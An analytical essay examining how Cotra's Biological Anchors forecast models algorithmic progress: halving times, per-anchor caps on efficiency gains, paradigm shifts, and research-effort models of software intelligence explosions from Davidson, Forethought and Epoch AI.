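Alexander doesn't name the research behind this claim. The closest match is Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition, where the halving times for the easiest and hardest targets differ by a factor of about 11. Nearly all of that difference comes from the unreliable 20-day figure for the hardest target. Hernandez and Brown found almost no difference between their two targets.

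The study gives a good reason to expect a difference, though not the one Alexander gives. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the same work, explains that an early method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. An early method might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard target, so better algorithms seem to account for almost all of the progress.

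Chess provides a clear case. Alexander's earlier review of Cotra's report, *Biological Anchors* (2022), reproduces a comparison by Paul Christiano between Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, and a modern program. Modern algorithms would have let someone win in 1995 with about 50 times less compute. Over 20 years that is a halving time of 3.5 years, as slow as the slowest rate Cotra assumed. But Christiano notes that the old algorithms basically can't reach the level of 2015 however much compute they get, so measured at that level, the gain has no clear limit. (These figures are for running a chess program, not training one.)

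Evidence from language models is mixed on whether requirements fall faster at higher levels of performance. Scher cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of running a model fell by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year at three levels of performance, and two studies that found faster price falls at higher levels. The pattern is weaker in his own data on training compute. The compute requirement fell by factors of 9 to 70 a year (median about 13) at the four lowest levels of his index, and by factors of 16 to 210 (median about 21) at the next four. The data for the higher levels also cover a later and shorter period, so the faster fall may not be due to difficulty.

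A forecaster can't simply apply the faster rate for hard targets to Cotra's anchors. If progress on a hard target looks fast because the old method would have needed an enormous amount of compute, then the starting requirement was enormous too. Suppose a method from 2020 would need 10^45 FLOP to produce transformative AI and a later one needs 10^30. That is a gain of 15 orders of magnitude, but a forecast that starts from the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP should count fewer than five of them. The faster rate brings the date forward only if the anchor's starting value was right anyway.

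### Changes of paradigm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a more fundamental objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He thinks that unless transformative AI arrives very soon, its developers will use a different approach that "eats computing power in a different way", rather than a more efficient version of today's methods. A trend fitted to today's methods would then not describe the new approach.

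Yudkowsky tested Cotra's halving times against history. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, then methods from before the transformer should match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice its compute. Methods from 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, and should reproduce any achievement of 2021 with about 50 times the compute it originally took. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with more than a few layers, so Yudkowsky thought these implications were plainly false.

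The later experiments with LSTMs support him on the transformer, whose advantage was already far more than twofold in training runs much smaller than GPT-2's. But the change can still be expressed as an efficiency gain, which Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) puts at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Researchers can add a new paradigm to the trend once it exists, but they can't use the trend to predict when the next one will arrive or how large it will be.

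Some older algorithms may be unable to match newer ones even with much more compute. In a discussion that *Biological Anchors* reproduces, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether the search technique of older game programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, beyond which returns diminish steeply. On this view, old and new algorithms perform similarly within the old one's range, and the new one's main benefit is that it can use more compute. Carl Shulman added that researchers generally find new paradigms once they have enough compute to experiment with them.

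On this view, capability could rise smoothly with compute even though the algorithms keep changing. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relationship would persist across very different algorithms. The existing data can't settle whether it does. In a forum discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a co-author of the image-recognition study acknowledged that its model assumes compute and algorithms can substitute for each other. The data contain too few unusual combinations of the two to test that assumption. The anchors describe such combinations, pairing 2020 algorithms with many orders of magnitude more compute than anyone had used.

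In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argues that Cotra's forecast estimates when one particular route to transformative AI becomes affordable, so it doesn't depend on current methods staying in use. If someone finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI arrives earlier, which makes the estimate a soft upper bound on the date. Cotra expected the model to give too low a probability for distant years such as 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found an entirely different route. Karnofsky also argues that a new paradigm is less likely than Yudkowsky thinks, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and the more frequent changes of approach before 2012 probably reflected a lack of progress.

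This defence works for an upper bound, but Cotra also used the result as a central estimate, arguing that other obstacles could cause delays of similar size. The defence works even less well for Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, developers in his framework reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up the current paradigm, and all algorithmic progress counts as additional effective compute.

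The upper bound also fails if current methods can't lead to transformative AI. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design would probably work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. Progress since then supports Karnofsky's view. On the index Scher used, GPT-4 scores 21.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, scores 65.9. Newer models also benefit from better data and reasoning training, so this comparison doesn't test the exact GPT-3 design, but neural networks clearly kept improving past the level where Yudkowsky thought they might stall.

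Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce transformative AI, researchers would find something better before then. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (early 2026), Alexander finds no such change of paradigm. He considers the nearest candidate, the reasoning models of 2024, too small a change to explain much of the forecast's error. He still credits Yudkowsky with the right overall direction, though what happened is that deep learning itself moved faster than Cotra expected.

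### The cost of simulating evolution's environment

The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems. *Biological Anchors* summarises the estimate as about 10^20 animals, each performing 10^5 FLOP per second, over 10^16 seconds. But a developer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate what those animals saw, ate and fled from. Improvements in machine learning wouldn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for that simulation.

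How much computation this adds depends on how detailed the environment is. If the environment received as much computation as the nervous systems, it would have 10^25 FLOP per second. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second for every 10-by-10-metre square, roughly what a good graphics card provides. This might be enough for a crude physical world. Giving each animal its own detailed surroundings, at 10^11 FLOP per second per animal, would bring the total to 10^47 FLOP, a million times Cotra's figure.

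How quickly the computation needed to simulate the environment falls may matter more than how large it is at first. Suppose the environment takes only 1% as much computation as the nervous systems, or 10^39 FLOP, and simulation methods never improve. Cotra's cap lets the nervous systems' share fall by five orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP, but the total would never drop below 10^39. With her other inputs, a developer in 2100 could afford only about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, so the anchor's median requirement would remain unaffordable through the end of the century.

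Cotra thought it likely that running the model would take more computation than simulating its environment. Presenting text and code to a model takes almost no computation, and programs that play video games used about as much computation as the games. Developers could also improve on nature, such as by using smaller populations and clearer tests of the behaviour they want. These points are convincing for the neural network anchors, which assume training similar to today's, but weaker for the evolution anchor if it really requires a rich world full of other creatures. The evolution anchor has a weight of only 10%, though, so it has little effect on the median date.

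### How widely recent gains have spread

General-purpose models offer a partial test of whether efficiency gains on one task carry over to others. Gundlach and colleagues found that running prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year across benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Such similar rates in four fields would be surprising if most of the progress came from tuning models to individual tests, unless developers tuned for all four equally.

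Scher's comparison of the two Qwen models also suggests a broad gain. He found the base versions, before post-training, very close in capability on a range of benchmarks, although the newer one took an eleventh of the compute. The saving therefore doesn't come only from teaching the newer model to reason at length. However, one company made both models, and it could have chosen the newer model's training data with the same benchmarks in mind.

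Indices that combine benchmarks are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method Ho and colleagues use assumes that one number can describe each model. An ability that lags behind has little effect on that number if most of the benchmarks test other abilities.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizon for software tasks accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The acceleration was less than half as large on METR's measure, which is closer to practical work. Neither figure separates the effect of better algorithms from that of growing compute.

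Some evidence also comes from outside benchmarks. Epoch AI examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Epoch AI sees this as a sign that AI is making contributors more productive. Programming is a favourable case because AI developers train their models heavily for it and a computer can check much of the work.

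All of this evidence concerns work on a computer. If a model can transform the economy by doing research and office work, most of the measured progress may well carry over, and the case for halving times as long as Cotra's is weak. If the model also has to control robots or learn from projects that last for years, the forecast needs a separate halving time for each of those abilities, and the slowest could determine the total compute requirement.

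## Why does each anchor have its own cap on total gains, and do the caps hold up?

Cotra set a separate cap on algorithmic progress for each anchor. The compute requirement can fall at most 100-fold for the two lowest anchors, 100,000-fold for the highest, and by amounts in between for the rest.

Cotra argues, in a passage Hadshar quotes, that if training a transformative model already takes little compute, as the lifetime anchor implies, then further algorithmic progress should be difficult and "there is not as much room to reduce compute requirements even further." This supports smaller caps and slower rates on the low anchors, but it doesn't determine specific numbers. Hadshar notes that Cotra's method for choosing them isn't very transparent.

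### The argument for unequal caps

Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

- There is some minimum amount of computation below which no algorithm could train a transformative model.
- This minimum varies less between anchors than the 2020 requirements do, so a lower requirement starts closer to it.
- Progress slows down as the requirement approaches the minimum.

Image recognition shows how savings can run out. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold saving in compute, of which a factor of 22 came from cutting the passes through the training images from 90 to 4. Going from 4 passes to 1 would save only another factor of 4. After that, researchers would have to process each image with less compute or learn from fewer images. Some participants in the forecasting tournament that Hadshar analyses also raised the possibility of a hard limit for image classifiers.

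Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites similar evidence from outside AI, an analysis of many classes of algorithm over several decades. On very large problems, close to half of the classes barely improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. This supports having some cap, but it doesn't show that the cap should be smaller when a problem needs less computation.

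The idea that a low requirement is close to the minimum is less secure. A requirement can be low because algorithms are already efficient or because the task is easy, and only efficient algorithms leave little room for improvement. Cotra says the lifetime anchor could be right if a fairly small network can learn a transformative task from examples one to ten seconds long. Such a network might still need far more practice than a person does, so better algorithms could save a lot of compute. She also describes a large network that learns about as efficiently as a human baby, which would leave much less compute to save.

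The evolution anchor clearly has a lot of room for gains, because evolution probably used far more animals than necessary. The size of an animal population depends on what its environment can support. Cotra estimated that about 10^21 animals were alive at a time, on average. If 10^16 were enough, over the same number of generations, that reduction alone would account for the anchor's whole cap of five orders of magnitude. She still left the anchor at 10^41 FLOP, partly because she might have underestimated evolution's computation in other ways.

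The model also applies the argument inconsistently, because every value in an anchor's wide distribution of possible requirements gets the same cap. A 2020 requirement of 10^33 FLOP can fall to 10^31 if it comes from the short-horizon distribution, but to 10^28 if it comes from the low end of the evolution distribution. On Cotra's reasoning, the room for improvement should depend mainly on how low the requirement already is, so the two floors should be closer together.

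The halving times have a similar problem. The medium-horizon median is ten times the genome median, and its halving time is two years instead of three. The evolution median is more than a million times the medium-horizon median, but its halving time is also two years.

### The floors compared with a human brain

The human brain is one example of how little computation learning can take. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives about 10^24 FLOP.

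The lifetime anchor starts well above this figure because she multiplied it by about 1,000, giving about 10^27 FLOP, to allow for the inefficiency of 2020 algorithms. GPT-3, for example, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. The forecast's figure is higher, at 10^28, most likely because she then lowered the probability of amounts companies could already afford. She ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted values up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution.

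The table compares each anchor's median floor with the brain's 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows the cap that would let the median requirement fall to that level.

| Anchor | Cotra's cap (orders of magnitude) | Floor as a multiple of 10^24 FLOP | Cap needed to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 2 | 300,000 | 7 |
| Genome | 3 | 3 million | 9.5 |
| Medium horizon | 3 | 30 million | 10.5 |
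| Long horizon | 4 | 10 billion | 14 |
| Evolution | 5 | 1 trillion | 17 |

The anchors' 2020 medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and their floors still span 10. If all the anchors shared one floor, the caps would have to differ much more than they do. Cotra's caps therefore imply that most of the difference between the anchors comes from the difficulty of the task, and that better algorithms can't remove it.

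All six floors are above the human level, so in the median case for every anchor, training in 2100 would still be much less efficient than a human childhood. Cotra cites some support for this from a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, which found that human-made artefacts tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. If training a model is like manufacturing a brain, a typical result would be between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP. The lifetime floor of 10^26 is below that range, the short-horizon floor is slightly above it, and the evolution floor is ten million times above the top of it. By this comparison, the lifetime cap is generous and the caps on the high anchors are too small.

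The brain may be an unfair comparison because evolution may have given babies an intuitive grasp of faces, language and physics, and finding those starting points took a great deal of computation. But the compute requirement covers only the final training run. If researchers found an equivalent head start through earlier experiments, they could reuse it in every later run without repeating the search.

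The head start also has to fit in the genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network with as few parameters as the genome has bytes, because they might first have to understand how the genome builds a brain. But she was considering a period of two to five years, and the caps apply until 2100. The high floors are plausible only if nobody finds a good substitute for evolution's search this century.

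### When the caps bind

If progress starts in 2025 and stops abruptly at each cap, the short- and medium-horizon anchors reach their floors in about 2045, followed by lifetime in 2048, long horizon in 2052, genome in 2055 and evolution in 2058. These dates fall within 13 years of one another, although the largest cap allows 1,000 times as much improvement as the smallest, because Cotra paired larger caps with faster rates, which partly offset them. If every anchor had a halving time of 2.5 years, the anchors would reach their floors between about 2042 and 2067.

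The model's median date, 2052, falls in the middle of this period. By then, four of the six anchors have reached their floors. These four have a combined weight of 70%, out of the 90% that Cotra gave to all six. Cotra gives no particular reason why algorithms should stop improving around mid-century. That timing results from estimates of how much room for improvement there is and how fast researchers will use it up.

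### Six years of gains against a century's allowance

The caps count improvement from the 2020 level, so they can be compared with progress since then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a measured rate of 3x a year, which compounds over six years to about 730x, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. That is more than the lifetime and short-horizon caps for the whole century, and nearly as much as the medium-horizon and genome caps. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year, six years give a million-fold gain, which exceeds every cap.

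Forethought chose a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency. This falls between an estimate of about eight months for training efficiency, which leaves out gains after pre-training, and one of about four months for running costs, which includes gains from cheaper hardware. The table shows when each cap would be reached if progress at a given rate began in 2020 and carried over fully to transformative AI.

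| Rate of progress | Cap of 2 | Cap of 3 | Cap of 4 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 2029 | 2033 | 2038 | 2042 |
| 3 times a year | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Halving every 6 months (Forethought) | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10 times a year (Anson Ho) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |

Even the image-recognition rate that Cotra started from would exhaust the smallest caps by 2029. In the solver benchmark she cited, compute requirements halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a total improvement of about 700,000-fold, or 5.8 orders of magnitude. Solvers therefore improved more in those 21 years than the evolution anchor allows by 2100, although this was an unusually successful field.

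One defence of the caps is that these gains are for capabilities models had already reached, while the caps limit reductions in the compute needed for transformative AI. Some of the gains, such as those from distillation, certainly don't carry over to that case.

The smallest caps depend heavily on this defence. If half of a threefold yearly gain carries over, measured in orders of magnitude, six years have used up 1.4 of the two orders that the lifetime and short-horizon anchors allow, which would leave a factor of less than four for the rest of the century. At the slower halving times of 13 to 18 months from small-scale evidence, six years would still use up between 1.2 and 1.7 orders of magnitude. The long-horizon and evolution caps are easier to defend, since using up 1.4 orders would leave 2.6 and 3.6 respectively.

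The definition of the 2020 requirement is a better defence of the caps. Cotra allowed researchers about two to five years to design a transformative model, starting from 2020 methods, so the anchors' starting values may already include some of the improvements since 2020. If two to five of the six years since 2020 don't count, a threefold yearly gain has used up only 0.5 to 1.9 orders of magnitude. No cap has been exceeded at that rate, although a cap of two orders of magnitude would still run out within a few years if progress continued.

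Efficiency measurements also miss new abilities, as Kokotajlo pointed out. Forethought argues that gaining new abilities has recently done more to make AI systems useful than achieving old ones with less compute, so the relevant progress may be faster than the measured rates.

Progress towards transformative AI could reach its limit soon, even if it has been fast so far. But to keep a cap of 2, a forecaster needs some reason to expect that progress will stop almost immediately. Cotra's argument shows only that low anchors should have lower caps than high ones, so it works as well with caps of 4 and 10 as with 2 and 5.

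### Whether scale justifies larger caps on high anchors

Efficiency gains that grow with the size of the training run are another reason to give higher anchors larger caps, and this reason holds even if low anchors aren't near a minimum.

The size of the effect depends on the invention. For growing a model during training, the projected gains at the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by only 0.6 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's caps differ by three. About five such inventions would together produce most of that difference.

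One invention as scale-dependent as the transformer would more than account for the differences between the caps. If Gundlach and colleagues' formula held that far, the transformer's gain would be about five orders of magnitude greater for a run of 10^41 FLOP than for one of 10^28. But the transformer was already among the 2020 algorithms, and most known improvements save about the same share of compute at every scale. This supports somewhat larger caps on high anchors, but not any particular number.

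### Other estimates of the limit

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the successor to Cotra's, doubling the level of software doubles the effective compute from every FLOP, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. A ceiling on software therefore allows the same proportional saving whether transformative AI needs 10^28 FLOP or 10^41. This avoids the inconsistency in Cotra's caps, but it leaves out her reasonable point that a method that needs more compute probably has more waste to remove.

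In that framework, the level of software also depends on research inputs rather than following a fixed halving time. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics, gives software research its own production function, a formula that relates research output to inputs.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, estimates that effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. This estimate includes better hardware as well as better software, so it isn't directly comparable with Cotra's caps of two to five orders of magnitude.

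A fairer comparison is with the total growth that Cotra's model allows. Between 2025 and 2100, the computation that a dollar buys can rise from 4 × 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, or 6.4 orders of magnitude. The largest budget grows from $1 billion to about $1.9 trillion, another 3.3. Adding the caps brings the total to about 12 orders of magnitude for the lowest anchors and 15 for the evolution anchor.

Even the low end of the 20 to 30 range is five orders of magnitude above Cotra's highest total. They differ partly because her total stops in 2100 and limits spending to 1% of one country's GDP, while the range depends only on physics. If hardware and budgets contributed no more than the 9.7 orders in her forecast, software would have to contribute about 10, twice her largest cap, to reach 20. Software would have to contribute less if the world built far more chips than she assumed.

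## Is progress better modelled as constant or as driven by research effort?

If the halving time is fixed in advance, algorithmic progress depends only on the date. In Cotra's spreadsheet, the medium-horizon requirement halves between 2035 and 2037 whether the field has ten thousand researchers or ten million, and whether or not AI does some of their work. But better algorithms come from research, so a forecaster can instead make progress depend on how much research gets done.

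### The research production equation

Models of this kind use an equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms have cut the compute requirement since some base year, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The other terms are:

- R, the research input, is the amount of research going on at a given time. It can stand for the number of researchers, for spending, or for a mix of labour and the computation that experiments use.
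- λ describes how well research works in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed only 1.41-fold, for example because people duplicate each other's work.
- β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research input can produce.
- δ is a constant that sets the scale.

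Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δ × R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the research input grows at a rate g_R, the top grows at λ × g_R and the bottom at β × g_A. Setting these equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R.

Efficiency growth settles at this rate from any starting point. If efficiency grows faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research effort, so progress slows. If it grows more slowly, progress speeds up.

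The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With returns of 1, efficiency eventually grows at the same rate as the research input. If the input grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the halving time for compute requirements is 1.7 years, slightly shorter than the shortest Cotra assumed. If it grows by a factor of 3 a year, the halving time is 7.6 months, which is close to the later measurements for language models.

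A constant halving time is a special case of the effort-driven model that applies when research input grows at a constant rate. This makes the two models hard to distinguish using past data. If the field grew steadily over the measured period, both predict the same straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their predictions differ when the growth rate of the input changes.

### What happens when the input stops growing

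Suppose efficiency is growing 3 times a year, λ and β are both 1, and the research input then stays at its current level. Efficiency now rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage:

A(t) = 1 + 1.1 × t

The next doubling in efficiency takes 11 months, the one after that 22 months, and the third more than three and a half years. After ten years, efficiency has risen 12-fold, compared with 59,000-fold if it tripled every year.

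Progress slows here even without a cap. The total gain from 2025 to 2100 would be about 83-fold, or 1.9 orders of magnitude, close to Cotra's smallest cap of two. A forecaster who expects the field to stop growing soon could defend a cap of that size without believing algorithms are close to a physical limit.

Under this equation, research input has to keep growing to sustain Cotra's halving times. A halving time of two years cuts the compute requirement about 1,000-fold in 20 years, so with returns of 1, research input also has to grow about 1,000-fold. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people work on AI software, most of them not on the most capable systems. Starting from 100,000 researchers, a 1,000-fold increase would mean 100 million. With returns of 2, the input only has to grow 32-fold. Spending on experiments can also supply part of the growth. But if returns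 are near 1, human researchers alone probably can't sustain even Cotra's rate until the middle of the century.

### What happens when AI supplies the input

AI could supply the missing researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R grows in proportion to efficiency A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

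Forethought works through examples in which the first doubling takes a month. With λ equal to 1, they look like this:

| Returns to research | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Successive doublings (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35× | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 1× | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 0.63× | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Progress keeps accelerating only if returns are above 1. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. With returns of 3, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into 81 days. This is impossible, so returns would have to fall at some point as algorithms approached physical limits.

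Below the threshold, progress slows, but it can still be fast for a while. Even with returns of 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first ten months. The number of chips also probably wouldn't stay fixed. If it grows at a steady rate, then with the same returns, efficiency eventually grows 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 2.3, times as fast as the number of chips.

### Davidson's model and the Direct Approach

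Among the successors to Cotra's forecast, Tom Davidson's 2023 model is the main one that treats algorithmic progress as driven by research effort. It starts from Cotra's probability distribution for the compute that 2020 algorithms would need. Its target is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

According to Open Philanthropy, research spending drives both software and hardware progress in this model, with diminishing returns and, for software, an eventual ceiling. As effective compute grows, AI can automate a larger share of tasks, including those in software and hardware research. This raises the research input, which raises effective compute further. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, which increases the money available for training.

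This feedback is easiest to see in the last stretch before full automation. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. With his best-guess inputs, crossing that gap takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about five if automation also contributes. The seven-year difference comes from hardware and economic growth as well as better algorithms.

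Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's. Research feedback explains only part of the difference, because Davidson also allowed for larger training budgets and for the possibility that developers could automate everything sooner by using enormous amounts of computation to run a less capable model.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, also from 2023, keeps the extrapolated trend. It multiplies the historical rate of progress in image recognition by a factor for how well that rate carries over to transformative AI. The factor comes from an internal poll and has a median of about two-thirds. The model's description gives a historical rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, but the simulation's specification uses 0.55. After the adjustment, these rates correspond to halving times of about 14 and 10 months.

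The Direct Approach also limits total gains, with a median limit of about five orders of magnitude, similar to Cotra's largest cap. Efficiency approaches the limit smoothly, but most of the slowdown comes in the last order of magnitude. The limit and the rate are both probability distributions, which fixes one of the problems with Cotra's single values, but neither depends on how much research is done.

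The Direct Approach assumes a constant trend, and its median of 2029 is 14 years earlier than Davidson's, so a constant trend doesn't always produce a later forecast. Most of the gap probably comes from the compute requirement, which Epoch AI derived from scaling laws and the length of text a model would have to write before a judge could tell it from a human expert. The two medians therefore can't show which treatment of algorithmic progress is better. Epoch AI notes that extrapolative models can overstate the chance of very long timelines. One likely reason is that they don't include any speed-up from AI doing research.

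### How large are the returns to research?

Since returns of 1 separate acceleration from slowdown, several groups have tried to estimate them. The method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the research input. Forethought lists Epoch AI's central estimates for five fields and adds a rough calculation of its own for algorithms in general:

| Field | Returns to research |
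|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure comes from comparing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought has very little confidence in this figure.

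Forethought's best guess for AI software today is between 1 and 4. This is higher than the image-recognition estimate because gains from post-training multiply those from better training algorithms, and because efficiency measurements miss new abilities. Each of these could double the estimate, but nobody has measured their actual effect.

These numbers are uncertain because each is one uncertain estimate divided by another. Counting researchers ignores changes in their average ability and in the computation each can use for experiments. The efficiency estimates for language models vary even more. The table below shows the returns implied by combining three of those estimates with three guesses about how fast the research input grows.

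| Efficiency gain per year | Input grows 1.5× a year | Input grows 2× a year | Input grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (small-scale test of recipes and datasets) | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 2.7× (predicting text, 2012–2023) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The results range from 0.4 to 5.7, on both sides of the threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes the published estimates as very uncertain and straddling 1. It adds that some of them assume efficiency only triples each year. Assuming a tenfold yearly gain instead more than doubles the estimated returns. But part of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few inventions such as the transformer, and research on a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat that part.

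Even a precise estimate of λ/β would not determine how much a sudden increase in research input speeds up progress. When the input grows smoothly, researchers can estimate only this ratio from the data, not λ and β separately. For example, returns are 1.4 whether λ is 1 and β is 0.7, or λ is 0.5 and β is 0.35. But if automation suddenly raises the research input tenfold, progress immediately becomes 10 times as fast with the first pair and 3.2 times as fast with the second.

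### Experiments need compute

Machine learning researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If the supply of chips limits how many tests they can run, extra researchers may add little to progress.

Economists represent this with a formula in which research input R combines labour L and experiment compute K:

R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The equal weights are for simplicity. ρ describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and more labour always helps. When ρ is negative, the fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on R. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines ρ = −0.2. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. The table shows how the ceiling changes with ρ if progress is proportional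 to R.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 10× | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 4× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

At 10 times the labour, the rows still differ only slightly, so an early speed-up from automation is weak evidence of how high the ceiling is.

Some historical evidence suggests that compute matters a lot for algorithmic progress. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed the literature and ran small tests for Epoch AI in 2025. They found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't have just scaled them up from smaller versions. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer is an example, because a researcher limited to very small experiments would have preferred the LSTM.

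Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. It also argues that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. It adds that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run once its result is clear, and that some improvements, such as better prompts and better tools around a model, need few large experiments.

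If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so R doubles whatever the value of ρ. A commenter on *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor* used this to argue that an explosion is possible even when compute and labour are poor substitutes. The condition for an explosion in the equation above is then once again that returns are greater than 1. The argument holds only if useful experiments stay the same size in effective compute. If researchers have to test each idea at a larger scale than the last, or with as much physical computation as the best models use, better algorithms don't let them run more tests.

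Forethought accepts part of the objection and lowers its estimate of returns with hardware held constant from a range of 1–4 to 0.5–2. It also concedes that the historical estimates may be too high for this purpose, because growing compute kept letting researchers work at new scales, where nobody had yet looked for the easy improvements.

Training time is another obstacle, since each generation of AI researchers has to be trained before it can help develop the next. Forethought thinks this is more likely to delay an explosion than prevent it. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can make the training run three times shorter and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. Later runs could then keep getting shorter.

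Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after AI fully automates AI research, with compute held constant. It also gives about a 20% chance that ten or more years of progress would happen in one year. Both figures are judgements that depend on the fragile estimates of returns.

### Limits on parallel work

The equation assumes that doubling the research input always speeds up progress by the same factor, 2^λ, even when there are already a billion researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. It gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory build robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to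 find improvements, install them and test them in sequence.

Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, replaces R with whichever is smaller, the raw research input or the amount of research that current tools can usefully divide up and recombine. He calls the second parallelization technology. One example is software that lets many AI agents work on the same project. In AI research, this technology has to overcome two problems. First, experiments contain long chains of computation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make any single one finish sooner. Second, a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work.

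What follows depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the research input, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- If it improves faster than the algorithms themselves but more slowly than the research input, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise forever.

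In the last case, a forecaster could still model progress with a constant halving time after AI takes over the research, though probably a shorter one than before.

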